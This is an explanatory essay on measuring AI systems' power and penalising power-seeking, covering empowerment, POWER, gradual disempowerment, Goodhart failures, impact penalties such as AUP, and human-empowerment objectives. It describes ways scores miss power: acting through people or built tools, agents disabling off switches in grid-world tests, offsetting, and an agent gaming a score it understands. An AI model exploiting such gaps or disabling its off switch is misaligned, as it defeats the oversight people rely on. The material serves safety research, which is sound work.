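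A measure can also give a low score because it gives too little weight to the future. Suppose a robot is locked in a booth for ten steps, then must choose one of eight rooms and stay there. Its empowerment is zero at every horizon up to ten steps and 3 bits at eleven. POWER takes the later choice into account, but the result depends on the discount rate γ. It is 0.50 when γ is 0.5, 0.64 when γ is 0.9 and 0.85 when γ is 0.99. A developer who computed the 0.50 figure might reasonably conclude that the robot was effectively switched off.

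A short horizon also hides risks that build up. If pressing a button causes an explosion one time in a thousand, empowerment for a single decision to press it or not is about 0.0005 bits, because the result reveals almost nothing about the choice. But a machine that presses the button every day for ten years has a 97% chance of causing the explosion, and its empowerment over those ten years is about 0.91 bits.

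The omission that matters most in practice may be other people. Suppose a machine in a locked cabinet can only send messages. A model of the cabinet alone has one state, so POWER is 1/2 and empowerment is zero. Now suppose that four clerks read the messages, and that each sets a switch up or down as the machine asks. The machine can choose among 16 settings, which gives it 4 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 16/17, or about 0.94. Even if each clerk gets the instruction wrong one time in ten, it has 2.1 bits. (A penalty in training would miss the clerks too if it used the model of the cabinet.)

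### Many agents with small scores

Agents can also have power together that none of their individual scores shows. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch on each floor, each controlled by a separate machine, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. If the upstairs machine sets its switch at random, the lamp's state carries no information about what the downstairs machine chose, so the downstairs machine has zero empowerment. The same is true with the machines swapped. If the two machines coordinate, they control whether the lamp is on, so their joint empowerment is one bit.

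In the multi-agent method of Shah and colleagues, each agent treats the others' actions as noise, so agents that get in each other's way could all score low even if they had a large effect as a group. In one of their simulations, a flock of 125 agents split into two bands moving in opposite directions, although no agent had a goal for the group.

One remedy is to score the agents as a group. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) proposes joint empowerment, which measures how much the agents' combined actions could determine the next state. Joint empowerment is an upper bound on each agent's empowerment, so a low joint score guarantees low individual scores. The staircase shows that low individual scores don't guarantee a low joint score.

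Adding up individual POWER scores is not a good substitute, because shut-down robots can have a higher total than working ones. A hundred shut-down robots have a total POWER of 50, since each still scores 1/2, while fifty working warehouse robots with 99 shelves each have a total of 49.5. An average misses the POWER that comes from controlling many things at once. If ten machines each control one valve with two positions, each has a POWER of 2/3, so the average is also 2/3. A single agent in charge of all ten valves could choose among 1,024 settings and would have a POWER of about 0.999.

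The power a group can have also depends on whether its members are rivals. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) extended the measure to several players. A related post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players compete for a fixed total. For games in which everyone receives the same payoff, a partial result in the post suggests that POWER is not scarce. If the pattern holds more generally, as the post hypothesises, rival AI systems would tend to limit one another's power, while systems with a shared goal would not.

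### Control lost in small steps

The agents don't need to coordinate or even know about each other. Suppose a town council makes 200 separate yes-or-no decisions a year and hands over one of them each week, always to a different AI system. Each system has one bit of empowerment and a POWER of 2/3, and never gets more. The council goes from 200 bits to none in just under four years, without any system breaking a rule that limits each to two bits.

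Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence in roughly this way, without a sudden jump in capabilities or any coordinated attempt to seize power. They observe that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and the people who earn that money decide what to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. If AI systems did most of this work, much of the pressure to keep people satisfied would disappear. The closest existing case is probably the rentier state, which is funded by something like oil revenue and so has less need to listen to its citizens.

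Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did what its operators specified. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. In the more extreme one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food.

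People might notice that they were gradually losing influence to AI and still fail to stop it, because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, an attempt to fix one part of society can put more strain on another. For example, a government could tax the profits of AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would help with lost wages, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

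Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have fought over earlier technologies and redirected them, and he expects conflict over AI too. In the town example, residents might vote out the council after the fiftieth handover and take the decisions back.

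The criticism seems partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail, and they don't estimate how often it would. Jedlička isn't reassuring either, since he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause severe social disruption. The mere possibility of this process means that a low score doesn't establish safety, because each system's score would be the same whether or not the town was going to regain control of its decisions.

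*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes. It suggests that much of the effort to manage this risk would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. This view fits Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and to track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. These measurements describe a society and could not be calculated from the scores of individual agents.

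### When a low score would count

A low score could support a claim that a system is safe if four conditions held:

- The model covers every way in which the system could affect people, including through other people and other machines.
- The score allows for the most that the system could learn to do, and not just for what it can do now.
- The horizon is as long as the system and its effects will last.
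- Someone has checked separately which outcomes remain reachable and found no catastrophe among them.

The first three conditions can stop holding after the assessment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of an agent and its environment together, given particular dynamics, a time horizon, a level of resolution and an amount of energy used. A low score therefore needs recalculating when someone gives the system a new tool, a longer contract or a bigger budget.

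An upper bound might avoid some of this work, since one can sometimes prove that a system's power stays below a certain level without knowing exactly what it is. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a chain of inequalities that helps to show what such a bound would achieve. With one intermediate step left out, it is

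B ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment ≤ T × log₂(number of actions)

where T is the number of steps. Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about an agent's goal by watching what happens. B is a floor that rises with individual power, which reflects how reliably the agent could reach each goal on a list. The floor assumes that all the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a person in mind as the agent, with a robot as helper, but nothing in the proof requires the agent to be human.

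The right-hand side is attractive because it depends only on how many actions there are and how many steps the agent gets. A machine with two buttons that acts once an hour has at most 24 bits of empowerment in a day, however clever it is and whatever the buttons are connected to. Using the bound still requires knowing that the machine has no other way to act, such as a radio that its designers forgot about. The bound also grows with every step, reaching 8,760 bits over a year. It hardly limits a system that writes text, since a single answer of 500 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000, could carry about 7,800 bits.

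No bound of this kind meets the last condition. Suppose an agent has an empowerment of one bit and there are 1,024 possible goals, one of which is a catastrophe. If there is no discounting and individual power is based on the agent's plain average chance of success across the goals, the inequalities imply that this average is at most about 16%. If the outcome of every action is certain, the agent can reach at most two of the goals, so the average is at most about 0.2%. But one of those two goals could be the catastrophe, and the agent would then bring it about every time it tried.

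A low bound can make the separate check shorter. If outcomes are certain, an agent with one bit of empowerment can bring about only two courses of events, and a person can examine both. With 24 bits there are almost 17 million. If outcomes are uncertain, the check also has to include whatever might happen by chance, because the exploding button has almost no empowerment for a single press. The check also has to treat machines that act on the same things as a group. Twenty machines with one bit each, all connected to the same water supply, can produce about a million combinations, but inspecting each machine's two settings separately would cover only 40 cases.

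## What happens when an agent is penalised for gaining power?

A low power score can mislead even if nobody has tried to lower it, and training an agent to score low makes this more likely. Researchers have still tried penalising agents for gaining power, and some of these penalties work well in small simulated worlds. They are a type of impact penalty, an amount developers subtract from an agent's reward when its actions change what it or others could do later.

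### How a score comes apart from power

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen to a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of the one that matters. The paper's examples come mostly from policy and statistics, but a measure of power can fail in all four ways.

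The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a system and keeps the one with the lowest measured power. If each score is the true power plus a random error, the chosen version probably has both low power and an error that lowered its score. When power and error are independent and follow the same bell curve, versions that score 3 points below average have, on average, only 1.5 points less power than the average version. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless, since picking low scores still lowers power on average, and a developer who knows how noisy the score is can correct for it.

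The extremal variant arises when selection pushes a system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Among ordinary office programs, those with fewer permissions probably have less influence. But the program with the fewest permissions might get everything done by asking the staff to do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

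In the causal variant, someone changes the measurement without changing what it is meant to track. For example, an engineer could lower a robot's empowerment by removing its cameras, but the robot could still knock over everything it could before.

The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a company paid its teams a bonus for every permission they removed from an AI system, the teams might grant useless permissions to remove later. The second party could also be the AI system itself, if it understood the score well enough to choose actions that the score misses.

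El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimising a proxy too hard can be either useless for the true goal or harmful to it, depending on how often very large gaps between the two occur. For a power penalty, a score that is always slightly wrong could therefore be safer than one that is nearly always exact but occasionally misses an enormous gain in power, since a strong optimiser is likely to find the exception.

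### Comparing with doing nothing

The simplest approach would penalise an agent for its total power. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) reports that earlier researchers had considered minimising empowerment to avoid side effects, because they thought an agent with more control tends to have larger side effects. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how the designer encodes the actions.

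A measure of total power can also miss an agent exchanging some options for others. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place. Some states become unreachable and others become reachable, so empowerment could stay the same, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. They therefore compare the reachability of each state separately.

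Their measure, relative reachability, starts from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there, falls with every step the journey takes, and is 0 if the journey is impossible. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline, a state that stands for what would have happened otherwise:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state)

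If breaking a vase cuts off 20 out of 100 states, and each of those states had a reachability of 0.9 before, the penalty is 20 × 0.9/100 = 0.18. Breaking a second vase would increase the penalty. An older method penalises an agent when it can't return to the baseline. That method gives the maximum penalty for the first vase, so it gives the agent no reason to spare the others.

The agent's total reward is its task reward minus a weighted penalty. The weight is meant to allow necessary damage but deter needless damage. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the large reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. An agent crossing a room saves only a few steps by walking through a vase, so the penalty should exceed the gain.

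Attainable utility preservation, usually shortened to AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could get if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define the agent's reward as

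R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

where R is the reward for the task, i runs over the auxiliary goals and λ is the weight. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The method is meant for designers who expect to get the task reward wrong and want to be able to correct it. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designers should have specified. An agent that stays able to pursue many random goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

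Relative reachability penalises only losses, whereas AUP also penalises gains, so it penalises gaining power. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch improves the agent's prospects for almost every auxiliary goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise that improvement.

### One choice at three weights

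A made-up case shows how the weight works. A robot in a mailroom has to deliver a parcel upstairs. It can wait, take the corridor, or take a master key from its hook and use a faster private lift. The designer has given it three auxiliary goals, and the first three rows show how well the robot could achieve each goal after each action.

| | Wait | Corridor | Master key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the archive | 3 | 3.5 | 6 |
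| Being in the server room | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Being at the charger | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute changes from waiting | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| The same, divided by 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Taking the corridor leaves the total at 10, so a penalty on the change in average ability would be zero. AUP's penalty is 0.1 because the robot gets closer to the archive and further from the charger.

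If this is a single choice with no later steps to consider, the robot's reward after the penalty is:

| Weight λ | Wait | Corridor | Master key | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.88 | Master key |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Corridor |
| 10 | 0 | −0.20 | −5.00 | Wait |

The robot takes the key if the weight is below 0.4 and stops delivering parcels if it is above 8. The designer wants a weight between these limits but doesn't know them in advance. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That works here because the first useful behaviour to appear, just below 8, is using the corridor.

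But whether the method works depends on the auxiliary goals. If all three concerned watering the mailroom's plants, taking the key might barely affect the robot's ability to achieve them. If the penalty before weighting were then 0.05 for the key and still 0.1 for the corridor, the key would beat the corridor at every weight. A designer who lowered the weight from a high starting value would see the robot take the key as soon as the weight fell below 20.

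### Experiments in grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in small grid worlds, each designed to bring out one kind of bad behaviour. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. In another, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In a third, a box blocks the agent's way, and to take the shortest route the agent must push it into a corner where nobody can get it out.

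The researchers scored behaviour on a scale where 1 is the best possible and 0 is the unsafe behaviour, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. In the box world, agents without a penalty scored 0, as did agents penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline. Agents penalised using relative reachability or the AUP measure scored close to 1.

In the sushi world, the choice of baseline determined the result. When the baseline was the starting state, agents penalised with either measure scored 0, because they took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. Eating is irreversible, so it counted as a loss whoever caused it. An agent with no penalty did better, scoring 0.8.

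Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison with five tests, each with one side effect the agent should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, or for rescuing the vase in the vase test. It lost 2 points for causing the side effect, but never saw this deduction. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67. The table shows which agents got the best possible outcome.

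| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalising losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
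| AUP, without a model of the world | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

AUP's advantage over relative reachability seems to come from two design choices, the baseline and the penalty on gains. Turner and colleagues themselves expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same choices.

The last row shows a problem with delayed effects. The agent had two steps in which to disable the switch before it shut down. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 in future reward. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the difference from doing nothing is only 1. The full version of AUP uses a model to predict what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing for several steps, so it compares disabling the switch with being shut down, and the penalty becomes large.

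In the crate test, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. If goals were unrelated, protecting it by chance would require an enormous number of them. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others.

These tests are better evidence about baselines than about weights. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Outside a laboratory, designers have no such score to use for tuning, and if they did, they could reward the agent with it directly.

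### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a set of test environments with billions of states and many possible side effects, whereas the grid worlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect each. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disrupt a pattern just by approaching it. The first agents trained in SafeLife did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

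In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build grey cells in marked places or remove red ones. The reward ignored green cells. They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard training method, run without a penalty.

Thirty random goals over billions of states would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers used only one goal. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward, although it had no intended meaning and was not chosen to protect green cells.

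| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build grey cells, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder method penalised the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the second and third tasks, the agent caused fewer side effects than it did under AUP but earned less reward. In the fourth, where the world changes by itself, it wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP therefore had the advantage of allowing reversible changes, such as moving a crate and putting it back, and of working in a changing world.

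The penalty weight had a narrow useful range here too. The default was 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what happened in the grid worlds, and the researchers couldn't fully explain it. The benefit also varied with the levels. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the default settings still left just over half of the side effects, while keeping 98% of the reward.

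SafeLife shows that a random auxiliary goal can protect things that nobody mentioned. It is much weaker evidence about power, because the hidden score counted damage to green cells and no task let the agent gain control over anyone or resist correction.

### What doing nothing would have led to

Every penalty of this kind depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and each simple choice of comparison causes trouble. If the agent is compared with the starting state, it has a reason to stop a person from eating, because eating changes that state. Comparing it with a world where it never acted avoids this, but causes a different problem when a robot is rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalised for as long as the vase stays whole. After collecting its reward, the robot puts the vase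 back on the belt, a behaviour researchers call offsetting.

AUP avoids offsetting with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalised once for saving the vase, and after that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe. Later work still uses this baseline, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

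But some offsetting is good. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no further reason to prevent that outcome.

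Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead rewarding the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks. To stop it from interfering with other people to keep those tasks possible, they compare it with an imaginary agent that has done nothing since the beginning. The real agent gets credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it, and the slower one determines how much. If the real agent could finish in three steps and the imaginary one in five, the credit is γ⁵. They prove that in a deterministic environment, this method gives the agent no reason to act except to complete its assigned task. In their grid worlds, the agent avoided both side effects and interference.

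This repair is less useful against power. An agent gets no extra credit for being able to finish in three steps, but no penalty either. In the mailroom, the robot would take the master key because it speeds up delivery and carries no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that in environments where nothing happens by chance, their method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which penalises only losses. In their earlier experiments with the same baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch.

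Going back to a baseline from the beginning also brings back bad offsetting. One answer is to keep rewarding the agent while its task stays done, so that it has no incentive to undo the task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that some tasks have no clear end, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a new reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that lets an agent close the door but stops it from putting the vase back.

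Doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. If the penalty is measured against an outcome that bad, almost any action escapes it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. An engineer could use "stay in the lane and slow down" as the baseline instead, but would have to work out a new default for every kind of task.

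### Goals that miss what matters, and weights that fit nothing

The mailroom example showed what happens when the auxiliary goals don't reflect a gain in power. More goals, or more varied ones, may help, but Lindner and colleagues argue that any such measure still needs some notion of value. A penalty on all change applies to both curing a patient and infecting one, because both depart from the same baseline. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can interfere with useful changes more than penalising losses does.

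If the concern is people, AUP also measures the wrong party's options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. Under AUP, a robot that dropped a resident's only house key down a drain would incur no penalty if none of its auxiliary goals involved the key, even though the resident could no longer get in.

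Lindner and colleagues think the penalty's weight is harder to set in a complicated world. Many real systems are chaotic, so a small movement now leads to entirely different weather later. A penalty that counted all these changes would be large even for walking across a room. If the designer lowers the weight until the agent can walk, the penalty may no longer prevent real damage. Describing the world more coarsely would hide some of the irrelevant changes, but a designer might not control how an advanced system represents the world.

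They add that an agent that predicts consequences more accurately will have a stronger reason to do nothing, because it foresees more of the changes each action would cause. Limiting its predictions would be a poor remedy, since it needs them to avoid side effects. In this respect, greater capability makes the penalty less useful even if the agent isn't trying to get around it.

### Abilities held by something else

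Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had worked on impact penalties, raised a more basic objection. The penalty tracks the agent's own abilities, so it can miss the abilities of something the agent has made. The agent could stay as weak as before while the total power working towards its goal increased.

A better weight wouldn't fix this, because the mistake is about whose power to measure. More auxiliary goals might not fix it either if the formula still measures only what the original agent could achieve. It is also a fairly natural way for a penalty to fail, since people who want more done than they can do themselves usually build tools or hire help.

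The measurement could include everything that the agent has made or set in motion. Someone would then have to decide what counts, for example whether to include a program that the agent wrote for a customer, or a colleague who acted on its advice. The measurement would also need a good model of what each of these can do. Another approach is to measure what people can still do, rather than where the power is. This would register people's loss of power whichever machine caused it.

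### Tests with language models

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt parts of this method to language models. They list three weaknesses of AUP: it requires optimal values for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee how often things will go wrong. Their method replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or simple checks that score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between an action's scores and those of a cautious default, such as deferring to a person.

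After each step, the method then changes the weight λ by a step size times (loss − target), where the loss is between 0 and 1 and the target is the rate of bad outcomes the user will accept. With a target of 5% and a step size of 1, a full violation raises λ by 0.95 and a safe step lowers it by 0.05. It therefore takes 19 safe steps to offset one full violation, and λ settles only if violations make up about one step in twenty.

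Overman and Bayati tested this on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, ethical violations fell substantially while the agent kept most of its reward. Violation rates came close to the targets in both tests.

This improves on guessing the weight, but other problems remain. The guarantee requires the default to be safe, which may not be true for a driving system. Somebody also has to notice each violation. A limit on the long-run rate of violations suits bad code, but not an irreversible seizure of power, because there would be no later steps in which to raise the weight. The overseers' scores need not measure power, so the result is evidence for this form of penalty more than for measuring power.

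A second test penalised harm directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another and may harm an absent team in the process. With a penalty on harmful favours, the share of "trap" favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours overall, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The penalty again reduced useful work, though by less for the safety gained than in the mailroom. Automatic feedback about what an earlier action had broken seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant a favour, which is guidance that a penalty on harm alone doesn't provide.

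### Evidence from small worlds

If a penalty fails in a small world, that is strong evidence against it. If a penalised agent takes a person's sushi away in a grid world with one conveyor belt, nobody should expect the same penalty to work better in a city. Grid worlds have been valuable for exposing such failures, and much of what researchers know about baselines comes from them.

Success in these worlds is much weaker evidence. The designers built each world around a failure they had already thought of, and the agents had few other ways to go wrong. An agent that can only move in four directions can't found a company, mislead an inspector or write another program. Regressional errors might show up in such a world, but extremal and adversarial ones mostly wouldn't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar warning about its own experiments, in which language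 models optimised a learned proxy for human judgement. The models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and the trends might not hold for models that could.

The best counterargument is that AUP still reduced side effects when scaled from dozens of states to billions, using a single arbitrary auxiliary goal. This suggests the correlation between different goals is real. But a correlation can hold for most actions and still fail for some, and a capable agent that gains from power will look for those exceptions.

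Overman and Bayati's coding test comes closest to the case that matters, because the agent was stronger than its overseers and had bad aims. But their method chooses among the agent's proposed actions at deployment. The agent wasn't trained against the penalty, so it had no chance to learn what the overseers overlook. Turner, who developed AUP, writes in his thesis that he does not present a reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power. A more informative test would train a capable agent against the penalty, give it useful things to gain that the formula leaves out, and measure those gains separately.

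## Is the power that humans retain a better safety criterion?

A measure of what people can still do would reflect the loss of the house key, which AUP misses. Several researchers have measured people's power this way, first to make robots helpful and later to make them safe.

### From the robot's options to the person's

Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics require a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, point out that a robot can't apply a rule about "harm" if it doesn't understand the word, and that even lawyers argue over what it means. They propose replacing each law with a form of empowerment. A robot would protect people by keeping their empowerment high, stay responsive to them by letting their actions influence what its sensors register,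 and protect itself by keeping its own empowerment high.

In one simulation, a laser blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. When the person is near the laser, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximises the person's empowerment would block the beam and let them pass. It would also avoid standing right next to the person, where it would be in the way.

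Salge and Polani acknowledge that the robot has to recognise people and know what they can sense and do. It also needs a long time horizon to recognise the benefit of an environmental law, which restricts people now to protect them from damage later. They don't offer the three rules as a complete ethics. One of the rules also requires the robot to increase its own power, which impact penalties are meant to prevent.

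Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, made the person's empowerment part of a reward for training:

reward = task reward + c × (the person's empowerment)

The task reward covers matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c is a weight. This assistant helps without guessing what the person wants. If heavy objects block a hallway, it clears a path and leaves the person to decide where to go. Most assistants instead try to infer the person's goal and help with that, which goes wrong when they guess badly.

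Du and colleagues tested an assistant that maximised a person's empowerment in a grid world where the simulated person was surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. They ran 100 trials with random goals. For comparison, an assistant that inferred the person's goal from two candidates succeeded every time if the true goal was one of them, and in 55% of trials if it wasn't. When every square was a candidate, it succeeded in 50% of trials. Its typical mistake was to put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information. The assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for the assistant that had the true goal among its two candidates.

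The researchers also tested the assistant with people playing *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft. Calculating empowerment took too long, so they instead rewarded the assistant for the spread of the craft's possible final states. Players succeeded significantly more often with this help. But chance can also spread out the final states, so the substitute works only if random disturbances are small and similar everywhere. Both experiments test whether the assistant is useful, and in neither did the assistant have anything to gain from taking power away from anyone.

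### Turning the number down

Some evidence that a person's empowerment matters for safety comes from a study of a character designed to reduce it. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes an attempt to make video game villains more interesting. The character looks three moves ahead and chooses actions that raise its own empowerment and lower the player's. It also gets a small bonus for staying where it can affect what the player senses, but it has no instruction to attack.

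In an arena surrounded by lava, the character approached the player and blocked the way. When the researchers let it push, it shoved the player into the lava and stopped every attempt to climb out. They then gave it the power to heal the player, which villains don't normally have. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed them whenever they were about to die, keeping them alive but too weak to escape. A living player gave the character something to control, which raised its own empowerment. When the researchers gave the character's own empowerment less weight, it let the player die.

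These are observations of a few scenarios, without statistics, and part of the result depends on a rule that made actions more likely to fail as a player's health fell. The researchers added the rule because losing health doesn't necessarily limit what a player can do within three moves. Without it, or a much longer lookahead, the character would have had less reason to injure anyone.

The study suggests that reducing a person's empowerment is a good way to hurt them. It doesn't follow that increasing it keeps them safe, because a player with many possible moves may still be unable to reach the exit.

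### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep human power as the target but replace empowerment as the measure of it. They object that empowerment has no clear connection to whether people can get what they want, doesn't account for human mistakes, and provides no way to weigh one person's power against another's. They also don't want an AI system to rely on guessing each person's actual goal, because goals change and behaviour may not reveal them.

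Their measure, individual power, starts from a list of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, such as all the states in which the person is indoors. The person's capability for a goal, C(g), is 1 if it is already satisfied. Otherwise it is γ times the capability expected at the next step, or 0 if there are no more steps. C(g) is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried, with a discount for delay. The probability comes from a model of how people really behave, including their slips and what they expect of others. Individual power is

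I = log₂ [sum over all goals of C(g)^ζ]

where the exponent ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

Suppose a diner can choose between two dishes and will certainly get the one they choose. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the diner's individual power is one bit. Another diner can choose between two lotteries, each of which gives one of two dishes with equal probability. This diner has four possible goals, one for each dish, and can reach each with probability 1/2. With an exponent of 1, the sum would again be 2 and the diners would tie. An exponent of 2 gives reliable choices more weight, so the second diner's sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is zero bits.

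Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a set of conditions. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change the score, and power over two unrelated matters must add up. They chose the discounting rule because it was the simplest that met their conditions. If a person can reach k goals with certainty, individual power is log₂ k. The measure is therefore still a count, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, but of goals on a list instead of options.

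To combine the scores of several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ [sum over all people of 2^(−ξI)]

where ξ sets how much the score protects those with the least power. Say ξ is 2 and four people have one bit each. The sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so P is 0. If one of them falls to zero bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum. The other three still contribute something, however powerful they become, so P drops below 0 and nothing they gain can make up for the loss.

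The robot's objective also covers the future:

L = −log₂ of the average of [2^(−ηP₀) + γ2^(−ηP₁) + γ²2^(−ηP₂) + …]^ρ

P₀ is the current value of P, P₁ is the next one, and so on, while γ is now the robot's own discount rate. The average runs over possible futures. The positive numbers η and ρ give extra weight to bad periods and bad futures, so the robot can't easily make up for a year in which humans have very little power by giving them a lot of it in another year.

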